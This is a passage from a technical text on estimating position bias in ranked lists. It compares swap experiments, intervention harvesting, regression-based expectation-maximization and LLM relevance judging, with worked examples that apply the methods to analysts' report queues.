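Suppose every item has a relevance of 0.40 and examination follows the formula with η = 1. The click-through rate is then 40% at rank 1 and 4% at rank 10. A direct swap of ranks 1 and 10 has a variance of (1.5 + 24) ÷ n, or 25.5 ÷ n. In a chain of nine adjacent swaps, ranks 2 to 9 each appear in two links, and the total variance is 229.5 ÷ n. This is nine times the variance of the direct swap, and the chain also needs nine times as many displays, since n is the number of displays per link.

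The true relative examination at rank 10 is 0.10. If the estimate happens to be exactly right, these are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Design | Total displays | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct swap of ranks 1 and 10 | 10,000 | 0.091 to 0.110 |
| Two links, through rank 4 | 10,000 | 0.083 to 0.120 |
| Nine adjacent links | 10,000 | 0.041 to 0.244 |
| Nine adjacent links | 90,000 | 0.074 to 0.135 |

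Although the chain also gives estimates for ranks 2 to 9, the same 90,000 displays could be split into nine separate landmark swaps of 10,000 each, which would measure every rank from 2 to 10 at least as precisely. The example's assumption that all items are equally relevant also favours the chain. In a real list, pairs near the bottom contain weaker items and get fewer clicks, whereas every landmark swap includes the system's first choice.

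Small systematic errors accumulate too. If something makes every neighbouring ratio 3% too low, the estimate for rank 10 will be 24% too low, and more data will not correct it.

Direct comparisons have this advantage only if they get enough displays. In simulations with existing logs from different ranking systems, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing each rank directly with rank 1 was usually less accurate than the chain, probably because few items moved between rank 1 and ranks far below it.

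Adjacent swaps are impractical for a long queue. Under the same assumptions, reaching rank 30 takes 29 links. With 10,000 displays per link, or 290,000 in all, the interval would still run from 0.4 to 2.5 times the estimate. An agency where 200 analysts each open one queue a day, 250 days a year, has 50,000 displays a year, so it would need almost six years to collect that data. A few links between ranks farther apart would need far less data and could still leave the top item in place on most displays.

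### A swap with faulty assignment

All these calculations assume that chance alone decides who sees which order. A test by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shows what can go wrong. People clicked the second search result much more often than the third, and Wikimedia's engineers did not know whether the second result was better or people preferred results near the top (*Write AB test measuring effect of swapping the second and third search*, 2016). Wikimedia's *Measure positional importance of search results* reports that, well before the test, rank 2 got 34,214 clicks and rank 3 got 16,213, or 0.47 times as many.

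From 7 to 25 April 2016, Wikimedia swapped results 2 and 3 for about half of its traffic. If rank explained the whole difference in click-through rates, the rates at the two ranks would stay the same after the swap, and if quality explained it, they would switch. Rank 2 still got more clicks than rank 3, but the gap was narrower. Wikimedia concluded that both rank and quality matter but did not work out how much each contributes.

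Under the position-based model, multiplying the ratio of rank 3 clicks to rank 2 clicks in the usual order by the same ratio in the swapped order cancels relevance and leaves (θ_3 ÷ θ_2)². If the ratio in the usual order was still about 0.47, the swapped ratio must have been between 0.47 and 1. That puts θ_3 ÷ θ_2 between 0.47 and 0.69.

But the two groups were not properly random. The analysis covers 295,129 sessions, 157,713 in the control group and 137,416 in the swapped group, a gap of 20,297. If each session had an equal chance of being in either group, the gap would exceed about 1,100 only one time in 20. The analysis excludes another 6,474 sessions that appeared in both groups.

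Wikimedia suspected a fault in how it had defined the control group. The software labelled only the people in the swapped group and counted everyone else as a control. Browsers that had stored an old copy of the logging script probably never received the new instructions, so their users were counted as controls. People with a stored copy had visited before, and regular visitors may search differently from newcomers.

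Sessions in the control group averaged 1.77 searches, and those in the swapped group 1.49. Swapping two results seems unlikely to have caused such a large difference, and worse results might be expected to make people search more. This casts doubt on Wikimedia's finding that the swap reduced engagement. A significantly larger share of control sessions included a click, but control sessions also had more searches, and so more chances to click. The swapped group clicked slightly more per search, though the difference was not significant.

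The estimate of θ_3 ÷ θ_2 is less vulnerable. If one group was simply more likely to click at every rank, the difference cancels within each ratio, but it does not cancel if regular visitors read further down the list than newcomers. Wikimedia could have avoided the problem by randomizing the order on its own servers, recording it with every display, and labelling both groups explicitly. Comparing the sizes of the groups on the first day would have revealed the fault early enough to restart the test.

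## Using changes of ranking that had already happened

Search companies already run A/B tests to find out whether a new ranking system, or ranker, beats the old one. These tests randomly assign each user or each search to one of the two rankers, which often rank the same item differently. If ranker A puts an item second and ranker B puts it fifth, the item lands at one of those ranks at random, much as it would in a deliberate swap. Agarwal and colleagues showed how to estimate examination from these differences and called the method intervention harvesting. Users see each list exactly as one of the rankers ordered it, with no added shuffling.

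### How a disagreement works as a swap

For each pair of ranks k and k′, the researchers collect an interventional set, which is every query-item pair that one ranker puts at rank k and another puts at rank k′. A reader sees only one of the two orders, so the researchers run the other ranker on the same search to get the second. No query has to occur twice, so the method also works for private collections such as email. But somebody must have kept the rankers and the data they used, or recorded both orders at the time. An agency that overwrites its scoring model at each update without recording both orders couldn't apply the method to its old logs.

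Suppose ranker A serves 3,000 searches and ranker B serves 1,000, and each search has one item that A puts second and B puts fifth. Readers click these items 450 times at rank 2 and 60 times at rank 5. The click-through rates are 450 ÷ 3,000 = 0.15 and 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06, so readers look at rank 5 only 0.4 times as often as at rank 2 (0.06 ÷ 0.15). Dividing the raw click counts (60 ÷ 450) would give 0.13, which is too low because the items were shown three times as often at rank 2.

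With three or more rankers, even click-through rates can mislead. Suppose rankers A, B and C serve 2,000 searches each. Half of the searches have an item with a relevance of 0.8, and the other half have one with a relevance of 0.2. A puts all these items second, and B puts them fifth. C is more accurate, and puts the more relevant items second and the others fifth. Readers look at rank 2 on 50% of displays and at rank 5 on 20%, so the correct ratio is again 0.4.

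| Relevance of item | Displays at rank 2 | Clicks at rank 2 | Displays at rank 5 | Clicks at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Total | 3,000 | 900 | 3,000 | 240 |

The overall click-through rates are 30% and 8%, a ratio of 0.27. That ratio is too low because C gave rank 2 a larger share of the more relevant items. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by dividing each click by a weight w, the total number of searches served by the rankers that put that item at that rank. Both A and C put the more relevant items at rank 2, so each click on them there counts as 1/4,000. Only A puts the less relevant items there, so each click on those counts as 1/2,000. The weighted total is 800/4,000 + 100/2,000 = 0.25 at rank 2 and 160/2,000 + 80/4,000 = 0.10 at rank 5, so the corrected ratio is 0.4.

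### Why relevance cancels

The proof starts with one item in the interventional set for ranks k and k′. Let P be the chance that any given search is the one this item belongs to. The rankers that put the item at rank k serve w_k searches in total, so on average the item appears there P × w_k times and gets P × w_k × θ_k × γ clicks. Dividing each click by w_k gives an average total of P × θ_k × γ. The same steps at rank k′ give P × θ_k′ × γ.

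Now add up all the items in the set, and write R for the sum of their values of P × γ:

weighted clicks at k = θ_k × R

weighted clicks at k′ = θ_k′ × R

R is the same in both lines because both cover the same items. Dividing one line by the other cancels R and gives θ_k′ ÷ θ_k, so nobody needs to know R or the relevance of any item.

The argument uses the same P for every ranker. If one ranker served more searches of a certain kind than another, R would differ between the two lines and would no longer cancel.

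### When the rankers serve different searches

The method therefore works only if the searches that arrive do not depend on which ranker serves them. Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018), in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*, call this condition "mild but crucial". A search here includes the words typed, the person searching and the items that person would find relevant.

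An A/B test meets the condition by design. Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2018), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, point out that the condition also holds when a company replaces one ranker with another, provided the mix of searches stays the same. That would make years of old logs usable, since most organisations update their rankers more often than they run A/B tests.

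This method is poorly suited to analysts' queues, because events change how relevant reports are. Suppose an agency changes its scoring model at the end of January, and a certain kind of report moves from rank 2 to rank 5. Analysts look at rank 2 on 50% of displays and at rank 5 on 20%. In January these reports have a relevance of 0.30, so the opening rate at rank 2 is 15%. If their relevance stayed the same, the opening rate at rank 5 in February would be 6%, for a ratio of 0.4. But an attack at the end of January raises their relevance to 0.45, so the February rate is 9% and the ratio is 0.6. The agency would conclude that its analysts read further down the list than they do. More data wouldn't help, because the reports are more relevant on every February display.

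Staff changes can have a similar effect. If new analysts arrive in the same month as the new model and open more of the items they see, the new model's ranks will appear to get more attention. Attention itself may also change, for instance if a busy month leaves analysts less time for each queue.

Random assignment protects against all of this, but if each person keeps the same ranker for a long time, people with the better ranker may learn that they seldom need to look far down the list. The two groups would then have different examination curves, and the estimate would mix them. Choosing the ranker separately for each search, as Agarwal and colleagues did on the arXiv search engine, gives readers much less opportunity to adapt to one.

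### Three ways to combine the comparisons

A log from several rankers gives a separate comparison for every pair of ranks, and there are several ways to turn these into one curve. Write c(k|k′) for the weighted clicks at rank k on items that another ranker puts at rank k′. PivotOne compares each rank directly with the first, like a landmark swap:

θ_k ÷ θ_1 = c(k|1) ÷ c(1|k)

AdjacentChain multiplies the ratios for neighbouring ranks, as with adjacent swaps:

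θ_k ÷ θ_1 = [c(2|1) ÷ c(1|2)] × [c(3|2) ÷ c(2|3)] × … × [c(k|k−1) ÷ c(k−1|k)]

Both ignore most of the available comparisons. PivotOne makes no use of an item that moved from rank 4 to rank 7, and neither does AdjacentChain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed AllPairs, which uses every interventional set at once. Let m(k|k′) be the weighted number of displays at rank k without a click, and let r(k,k′) be the average relevance of the items in the set, which is the same at both ranks. AllPairs looks for the values of θ and r that maximize

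Σ over all k ≠ k′ of { c(k|k′) × log[θ_k × r(k,k′)] + m(k|k′) × log[1 − θ_k × r(k,k′)] }

Here θ_k × r(k,k′) is the predicted click-through rate. The first term increases with higher predictions where people clicked, and the second increases with lower predictions where they didn't, so the sum is greatest when the predictions are as close as possible to the observed rates. Each set has its own r, but the same θ_k has to fit every set that involves rank k. For ten ranks, AllPairs uses ten values of θ and 45 values of r to fit 90 observed rates. At the end, the researchers discard the values of r and divide each θ_k by θ_1.

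Larger sets have more influence on the result. Suppose a few items that moved between ranks 1 and 3 suggest a relative examination of 0.55 at rank 3, while many items that moved between ranks 1 and 2 or between ranks 2 and 3 suggest 0.45. PivotOne would give 0.55 and AdjacentChain 0.45. AllPairs would give a value between them, much closer to 0.45.

### Tests on arXiv and Google Drive

Agarwal and colleagues tried AllPairs on two live search engines where they could compare it with deliberate swaps. On arXiv they used three rankers trained with different methods and data. They confirmed in a separate experiment that the three were about equally accurate, so readers lost little or nothing by getting one instead of another. On Google Drive they used an A/B test of the existing ranker against a new one.

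| | arXiv | Google Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 14 May to 1 August 2018 | Two weeks in April 2018 |
| Queries | About 53,000, half of them for harvesting | 877,689 |
| Rankers | 3 | 2 |
| Ranks covered | 21 | 5 |
| What chance assigned | Each query | Each user |
| Agreement between rankers | Same rank in all three for 7.39% of documents | Identical top five for 75.26% of queries |
| Query-item pairs linking ranks 1 and 2 | 13,625 | 19,516 |
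| Query-item pairs linking ranks 1 and 5 | 5,231 | 244 |
| Query-item pairs linking ranks 4 and 5 | 6,783 | 92,343 |
| Benchmark | Landmark swaps over the same period | Adjacent swaps at another time, with another ranker |

On arXiv, the AllPairs curve had much the same shape as the curve from landmark swaps and stayed mostly inside the swap curve's 95% confidence interval. The AllPairs interval was much narrower, probably because a landmark swap gives information about only one result per search. With harvesting, about 93% of the documents had different ranks under different rankers, so a single search could contribute many results. The swap curve's interval was wide enough to fit a fairly wide range of curves, so staying mostly inside it is a lenient test.

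The Drive rankers were much more alike. Even when their top fives differed, 74.5% of the results were at the same rank in both. Neighbouring ranks make up 86% of the entries in the Drive interventional sets, compared with 29% for the top ten ranks on arXiv. PivotOne would have had to estimate examination at rank 5 from only 244 query-item pairs, while AllPairs could also use the tens of thousands of pairs that linked neighbouring ranks. The AllPairs curve closely matched the benchmark from adjacent swaps, but a regression-based estimate on the same data differed from it substantially.

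The two tests support the method for short lists and for the upper part of longer ones. Drive displayed only five results, and arXiv's benchmark was imprecise, so neither test can show how accurate harvesting would be at rank 50 of an analyst's queue.

Aslanyan and Porwal (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, object to harvesting because running a second ranker can affect users and adds record-keeping, as a deliberate swap does. This objection is weaker when the organisation wants to compare two rankers anyway. An agency testing a new scoring model against the current one would only need to record both scores for every item and choose the model for each queue at random.

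### How much data, and how different the rankers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated clicks, for which they knew the correct curve. They used a public collection of Yahoo search results with human judgements of relevance and made attention follow the (1/k)^η formula, usually with η = 1. Two rankers typically served 99,720 simulated queries each, and the researchers estimated examination over ten ranks. AllPairs recovered the true curve, while AdjacentChain needed at least ten times as much data to be as accurate.

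They varied how similar the rankers were by training them on data that overlapped by 1% to 99%. AllPairs remained accurate over most of this range. It did worse when the rankers were nearly identical, because few items then changed rank. It also did somewhat worse when the rankers were very different, because many items in one ranker's top ten fell outside the other's, so those items couldn't be used to compare two of the ten ranks. AdjacentChain did better with similar rankers, which produce many one-rank moves, but never beat AllPairs.

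Steep curves caused much larger errors, partly because of how Agarwal and colleagues measured error. They squared the difference between the true and estimated values of θ_1 ÷ θ_k, the number that engineers use to weight clicks. At rank 10 this number is 10 if η is 1 and 100 if η is 2. An estimate that is 10% too high is off by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second, so the squared error is 100 times as large. Steep curves also leave less data at the bottom ranks, because readers who rarely reach those ranks click on few items there. An agency would have the same shortage at the bottom of its queue, which is the part it most wants to know about.

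Stray clicks on irrelevant items made little difference to the estimates, because in the model they raise an item's apparent relevance by the same proportion at every rank, and relevance cancels out of the estimates. The estimates also stayed accurate when one ranker served far more searches than the other. However, all the simulated readers followed the position-based model, so the results show how much data the estimators need but not whether real readers behave that way.

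### Whether the rankings link every rank

However much data there is, the rule that Chen and colleagues proved requires shared items to link all the ranks. An item links two ranks when different rankers place it at each of them. If successive scoring models reorder the top ten reports in a queue and the reports at ranks 11 to 30, but never move a report between the two groups, the agency can compare rank 12 with rank 25 but can't compare either with rank 1.

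Within a linked group of ranks, fixing one value of θ determines all the others, because the items shared between ranks put them on the same scale. Each separate group can have its own scale, so if there are K groups, setting the scale of one leaves K − 1 unknown.

Chen and colleagues suggest supplying the missing links with K − 1 deliberate swaps, each shown often enough to measure its effect. For two groups, they would move one item between them. By the variance formula for a single swap, an item with click-through rates of 10% and 2% at the two ranks would need 16 times as many displays as one with rates of 40% and 32% for the same precision. An analyst's queue rarely contains the same report often enough for this, so the agency would have to swap whichever reports were at ranks 10 and 11 on many different days, which amounts to an ordinary adjacent swap at a single point in the list.

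The alternative is to assume that two neighbouring ranks in different groups get equal attention. This requires no experiment, but any real difference in attention between them becomes an error in the scale of a whole group. In a simulation with two separate groups of ranks, a standard method's relevance estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Adding the missing swap raised it to 1.00, and assuming equal attention raised it to 0.975. The assumption is riskiest at a page break or the bottom of the screen, and a model that scores items in batches or a display that splits the queue into pages could easily leave a gap in the links there.

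Chen and colleagues also checked TianGong-ST, a large public log of real searches. Some queries occurred several times with their results in different orders, which was enough to link all the ranks. But when they allowed examination to depend on the type of result as well as its rank, the log split into 2,900 separate groups. Small samples can also leave some ranks unlinked. In tests on two public ranking collections, all the ranks were reliably linked only when the sample exceeded about 2% of one collection and 50% of the other.

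A complete set of links can still give a poor estimate. Hager and colleagues warned in 2025 that real data may contain too few moves between ranks to recover the curve, even when this is possible in theory. They also simulated readers whose behaviour the click model could not fully reproduce. The estimated curve was then wrong even with fully random lists, and it got worse as the ranker placed particular items more consistently at particular ranks. Weighting each display by the inverse of how often that item appeared at that rank, much as harvesting does, removed the error added by consistent placement as long as there was some randomization, but it did not remove the error from the faulty model.

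### Logs that no one randomized

Rankings also change when the ranker stays the same. On a shopping site, items sell out, new ones arrive and popularity shifts, so the same search can rank an item differently in the afternoon than in the morning. Aslanyan and Porwal used such changes to estimate examination on eBay down to rank 500, compared with roughly 20 ranks in earlier work.

They started with 0.2% of eBay's searches over four months. To keep relevance constant, they compared an item only with itself, for the same search on the same day, and only if its price hadn't changed. They left out auctions, whose appeal depends on the current bid and the time remaining. Then they kept the query-item pairs that appeared at two ranks and got a click at one of them but not the other. About 40,000 pairs from web searches remained. If the ranks are a and b, the chance that the click came at rank a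 is approximately

θ_a ÷ (θ_a + θ_b)

Relevance cancels out, so if 100 such pairs appeared at ranks 4 and 20, and 75 of the clicks came at rank 4, readers look at rank 20 about a third as often as at rank 4. The final curve is the one that makes all the observed clicks most probable. Fitting it means estimating one value for each of the 500 ranks, whereas AllPairs would also have to estimate an average relevance for each of the 124,750 pairs of ranks.

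On the web, attention declined smoothly with rank. On mobile phones, it fell sharply near rank 25, recovered at rank 40, fell again around rank 65 and recovered at rank 80. The app loaded 40 results at a time, and Aslanyan and Porwal think people scrolled quickly past the end of each batch and then regained interest. When they estimated attention at only ten ranks and interpolated between them, the dips disappeared from the curve. An agency whose software loads a queue in batches should be wary of interpolating between ranks, because doing so could hide similar dips.

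Aslanyan and Porwal had no randomized experiment to compare with their curve. They found that a ranking model trained with it was better than an uncorrected one at distinguishing clicked from unclicked items at a fixed rank, by 3.4% at rank 1 and 6.8% at rank 16. But an item may climb the list because it is becoming popular that day, and people may click it more for the same reason. This would make the curve too steep, and filtering by date and price wouldn't remove the effect.

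The formula also assumes that click-through rates are low, as they are on eBay. If an item's rates are 40% at one rank and 20% at another, the odds that the single click came at the higher rank are (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6), or 2.7 to 1, though readers look there only twice as often. Analysts may open a large share of the reports near the top of a queue, so the approximation could be poor at the ranks with the most data.

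The Chinese search engine Baidu has released a log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) applied PivotOne, AdjacentChain and AllPairs to a cleaned sample of about 2.4 million sessions. The analysis used documents that had appeared at different ranks for the same query, so only repeated queries could contribute. The training part of the sample has 11.7 million query-document pairs and 14.5 million displays of them, so at least three-quarters of the pairs appeared only once and gave no information about rank.

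All three estimators and a regression-based method produced broadly similar curves, with attention concentrated at the top. This agreement suggests the calculations were done correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the curve is right, because the three harvesting estimates share the same data. If documents changed rank because the news had changed, all three would be wrong in the same direction, and there was no swap experiment to check them against. Correcting for position bias made click predictions more accurate on the Baidu data, but it did not consistently improve rankings as experts judged them.

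*Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) sets stricter conditions for such logs, ruling out harvesting when the ranking process is unknown or when only one ranker produced the data. Many analysts' queues would have only one ranker. In *Contextual Position Bias Estimation Using a Single Stochastic Logging Policy*, Di Benedetto, Buchholz and colleagues replace the several rankers with a single one that varies its own order at random. That requires changing what people see, so an agency with one fixed model and no record of earlier ones cannot use harvesting until it changes the order of the queue.

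## Estimates that leave the order alone

An agency with one scoring model and no record of earlier ones still has two options that don't reorder the queue. It can try to separate attention from relevance statistically, using what it knows about the items, or it can record which items reach the analyst's screen.

### Guessing which unopened items people saw

If every item in a fixed list has its own relevance value, almost any examination curve fits the clicks. Wang and colleagues narrowed the range of possible curves by requiring items with the same features to have the same relevance. In email search, the features might include a message's age and how many of the search words it contains. Two messages with identical features can land at different ranks because the other messages in their result lists differ. If their click-through rates differ, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference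 to examination.

The method is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part here is whether the reader looked. Wang and colleagues call it regression-based expectation-maximization, and it works like this:

1. Start with a guess for each θ_k and for the relevance γ of each item.
2. For each item that the reader did not click, calculate how likely it is that the reader saw it, and how likely it is that the item was relevant:

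   P(seen, given no click) = θ_k × (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − θ_k × γ)

   P(relevant, given no click) = (1 − θ_k) × γ ÷ (1 − θ_k × γ)

A clicked item counts as both seen and relevant.
3. Label each item relevant or irrelevant at random, using these probabilities, and train a model to predict the labels from the items' features. Its predictions become the new values of γ.
4. Set the new θ_k to the estimated share of displays at rank k that readers saw. Each click counts as 1, and each unclicked item counts as its probability of having been seen.
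5. Repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

Suppose the current guesses are 0.5 for θ_2 and 0.4 for the relevance of every item at rank 2. The predicted click-through rate is 20%, and an unclicked item has a 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5% chance of having been seen. If readers clicked on 260 of 1,000 displays, the new θ_2 is (260 + 740 × 0.375) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.54. The same clicks raise the average relevance label from 0.40 to 0.445. The procedure therefore attributes the 60 clicks above the predicted 200 partly to attention and partly to relevance. Over many rounds, the split depends on how often readers click similar items at other ranks.

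Wang and colleagues applied this method to Google's email and file search, with about 4 million searches a week and around five results per search. The relevance model stopped improving after about ten rounds. On both services, the estimated curve was close to the one from adjacent swaps, while the raw click-through rate fell more steeply with rank. In email search, a ranking model trained with the estimated curve scored 1.95% higher than an uncorrected one, compared with 2.14% higher for a model trained with the swap curve. In file search, neither curve made much difference.

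They also trained a simpler model to predict clicks, with rank as one more feature. It predicted clicks about as well as regression-based expectation-maximization, and slightly better in file search, but its examination curve was further from the swap curve. When they removed rank from the model and sorted email results by what remained, the ranking was 4.44% worse than that of a model that ignored position bias. When rank and relevance are correlated, a model can attribute clicks to either one and make the same predictions, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that its examination curve is right.

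### The same method on Google Drive

Agarwal and colleagues, including two of the same Google researchers, also tried regression-based expectation-maximization in their Google Drive test of AllPairs. This time the estimates were far from the swap curve.

The swap curve is unlikely to be wrong, because AllPairs closely matched it using the same searches. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the method estimated five values from hundreds of thousands of searches. Agarwal and colleagues point to the relevance model. They argue that an accurate one is as hard to build as the ranking system itself, and that errors in it bias the method's curve. They did not test whether such errors caused the problem on Drive.

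It is easy to see how such an error would spread. Let γ_k be the true average relevance at rank k and f_k the average that the model predicts from the features. The fitted curve has to reproduce the observed click-through rates, so, approximately,

estimated θ_k × f_k = θ_k × γ_k

If f_k is too high, the estimated θ_k must be too low to compensate. Suppose average relevance is 0.40 at rank 1 and 0.20 at rank 5, and readers always look at rank 1 but look at rank 5 half the time. The click-through rates are then 40% and 10%.

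| Relevance model | Predicted relevance at rank 1 | Predicted relevance at rank 5 | Estimated relative examination at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Lacks information that the ranker uses | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Includes features that depend on past rank | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The second row could arise if a contractor's scoring model used source ratings that the agency's statisticians could not see. The top items would then be better than their visible features suggest, and the statisticians would attribute the extra openings to attention. The third row could arise if the features included how often analysts had opened similar reports before. Those counts are high partly because the reports used to be near the top, so the relevance model would include some of the effect of attention in its estimate of relevance.

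These errors bias the estimates in opposite directions, and more data corrects neither. The Google teams could tell the good estimate from the bad one only because they had swap curves to compare them with.

### Learning the ranking and the curve together

Ai and colleagues noticed that the usual correction for position bias, which divides clicks by examination to recover relevance, also works in reverse. Dividing clicks by relevance gives an average equal to examination:

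average of clicks at rank k ÷ γ = (θ_k × γ) ÷ γ = θ_k

The Dual Learning Algorithm trains a ranking model and an examination curve at the same time, using each one's current estimates as weights for training the other. It runs continuously on ordinary clicks, so it can follow changes in readers' habits without a new experiment. Ai and colleagues proved that it finds the right answer under certain conditions, and in their tests it produced better rankings than a correction based on randomization.

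Each half of joint learning depends on the other being right. Luo, Chen and colleagues, a team that included a Baidu researcher, argue in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) that most tests had hidden this weakness by simulating clicks on lists from a poor ranker, where rank and relevance are only weakly related. When the ranker is good, joint learning attributes to attention some clicks that were due to relevance. In simulations where the true examination curve was known, it greatly overestimated examination at the top ranks relative to rank 10.

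Their remedy is to train a model to predict the ranker's scores from the documents' features, then freeze that model and learn what rank adds. They average the result for each rank over all the documents, instead of only those the ranker placed at that rank. This makes the ranks comparable, much as shuffling would.

The tests on Yahoo data measured ranking quality with a score that has a maximum of 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. When the simulated ranker kept improving, joint learning scored 0.750, the corrected version 0.768 and a correction based on randomization 0.767. When the ranker was weak throughout, joint learning scored 0.758, only 0.005 below the correction based on randomization. Correcting joint learning therefore matters most when the ranker is good, as an agency would hope its own is. However, the simulated ranker used only features that were also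 available to the method. If a real ranker used anything else, some of the confounding would remain.

### Agreement without a benchmark at Baidu

Hager and colleagues had no swap curve for comparison on Baidu's log, but regression-based expectation-maximization agreed with the three harvesting methods there. Harvesting compares each document only with itself, while regression-based expectation-maximization compares documents with similar text, so this agreement is better evidence than agreement among the harvesting methods alone.

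Hager and colleagues think documents probably changed rank because Baidu's ranker responded to information about the search that is missing from the log. If the ranker moved documents up the page when that information made them more relevant, all four methods would overstate the effect of rank.

The rankings don't show whether the harvested curve is correct either. When Hager and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on the clicks, weighting them by the curve lowered the model's score on expert judgements from 7.25 to 6.30 with one training method and from 8.48 to 7.45 with another. BM25, a long-established word-matching formula, beat all their click-trained models. But the experts may not have valued the same documents as readers, and many of the documents they judged were ranked too low for readers to have seen, so a correct curve could still fail to improve the rankings.

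### A language model as the judge of relevance

The travel site Viator replaced the relevance model with a language model that had never been trained on its clicks. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* is the report on this work. In it, GPT-4o-mini gave each result in 8,439 logged searches a relevance score from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the click-through rates of results with the same score at different ranks:

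θ_k ÷ θ_1 = average over all scores s of (click-through rate at rank k for score s ÷ click-through rate at rank 1 for score s)

Viator shows its results in a grid, and the estimates picked up details that a smooth formula would miss. In the second row, for example, examination rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, at the edge of the screen.

The method assumes that among results with the same score, those ranked higher are no more relevant. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* acknowledges that this is credible only if the judge has essentially all the relevant information that the ranker has. Suppose two tours both score 70, but the ranker has data showing that similar travellers usually book one of them, so it puts that one first. The method will attribute that tour's extra clicks to its position. A more capable judge would have the same problem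 unless it had the booking history.

To test the assumption, the researchers estimated separate curves for results scoring 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100. The three curves were nearly identical, which rules out an error that varies with the score. But if the ranker's extra knowledge helped equally in every range, all three curves would be too steep by the same amount and would still match.

An agency may have a better number to hold constant, the score its own model used to sort the queue. A report's rank depends only on its own score and the scores of the other reports that day. A report scoring 0.80 might be third on a quiet day and fifteenth on a busy one, so the agency could compare how often analysts open such reports at the two ranks. But analysts have less time on busy days, and whatever produced the extra reports may have made all of them more relevant. Reports with the same score will also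 seldom differ enough in rank to compare rank 1 with rank 100.

### Showing the uncertainty, or avoiding the curve

Most of these methods give a single value for each θ_k, even when many values fit the log equally well. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) instead estimates a probability distribution for each θ_k. In a simulation of 100,000 searches with five results each and a true curve of 1/k, these distributions centred on the correct values, whereas an ordinary version of the model underestimated examination at the first three ranks.

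A wide distribution at rank 30 would be a useful warning that the log contains little information about that rank, but the width is only a rough guide. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that their fitting procedure can, in theory, shrink every distribution to a single point, so in practice the width depends partly on when training stops and on a setting that rewards uncertainty. The width also wouldn't reveal confounding, because a model without access to the source ratings could produce a narrow distribution around the wrong curve.

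Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, correct for position bias without estimating examination. They predict each item's rank from its features and record how far the actual rank was from the prediction. They combine these differences with the features as extra inputs when training a model on clicks, and set the extra inputs to zero when the model ranks new items. The method beat earlier corrections on simulated clicks and on Baidu's log, where they judged it against expert ratings. It could help an agency train a better scoring model, but it produces no examination curve, so a supervisor couldn't use it to find out how far down the queue people look.

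Apart from harvesting, only two of these ways of estimating a curve from clicks have been tested against a swap experiment on a live service. Regression-based expectation-maximization did well in one test and badly in another, and Google's simpler model, which uses rank as a feature, did worse in the one study that tried it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis tested their curves only in simulation, as did Luo and colleagues. Viator's researchers had no known or randomized curve to compare with theirs, though they planned live tests of the ranking model they trained with it.

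### Checking click models against gaze

Gaze recordings can show whether a model that fits the clicks also estimates attention correctly. de Leon-Martinez (2025), in *RecGaze*, released recordings of people choosing films from carousels, the sideways-scrolling rows of titles on streaming sites. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed data from 87 participants who each chose one film from each of 30 screens. Removing accidental clicks left 2,375 screens, each with ten rows of fifteen films, with five visible at a time in each row. They counted a film as examined if the participant's gaze rested on it for at least 60 milliseconds.

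Participants looked at every position on at least 250 screens, more than 10% of the total, but they never clicked on some positions. A position-based model fitted only to the clicks would estimate examination at those positions as zero or close to it.

Kang and colleagues also found that the chance of a click after a look varied with position, contrary to the position-based model. Differences in relevance may explain part of this variation, because the films in each row ran from most to least popular.

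de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, fitted several click models to the same recordings. Some inferred examination from clicks, and one learned it from gaze. The gaze-based model predicted clicks best and came closest to people's real viewing patterns. Some models that predicted clicks well still gave unrealistic patterns of examination, as with Google's model that used rank as a feature. A film menu is very different from an analyst's queue, so the size of these errors may not carry over, but the problem of judging a curve by its click predictions does.

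### Recording what reaches the screen

Nobody can examine an item that never reaches the screen. An item that does reach it may still go unread. The examination probability is therefore the product of two chances:

θ_k = P(item k reaches the screen) × P(analyst looks at it, once it is there)

The first chance is an upper limit on θ_k, and an organization that manages its own workstations can measure it without reordering anything. The queue software needs to record which rows are visible and for how long, whether the window is in front, and whether the workstation is unlocked. Baidu's log records whether a result scrolled off the screen, though Hager and colleagues did not use that information.

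Suppose an agency records 1,000 displays of a 200-item queue, and the item at rank 30 reaches the screen on 350 of them. Analysts cannot have looked at it on the other 650. This upper limit requires no click model or estimate of relevance, and it is absolute, whereas reordering gives only a ratio to rank 1. If analysts open the item on 40 displays, they must have looked at it on at least those 40, so θ_30 is between 0.04 and 0.35.

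These limits can expose a bad statistical estimate. If regression-based expectation-maximization gave a relative examination of 0.60 at rank 30, θ_1 could be no higher than 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or 0.58, so analysts would have to ignore the top item on more than 40% of displays. If that seems implausible, the estimated curve must be too flat. The limits are much less useful for detecting a curve that is too steep. An estimate of 0.05 would fall within them even if the true value were 0.30, because analysts might have scrolled past the item without reading it.

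Time on screen narrows the range. A row visible for less time than a single fixation, as can happen during a fast scroll, was probably not read. If that happened on 100 of the 350 displays, the practical upper limit would fall to 0.25.

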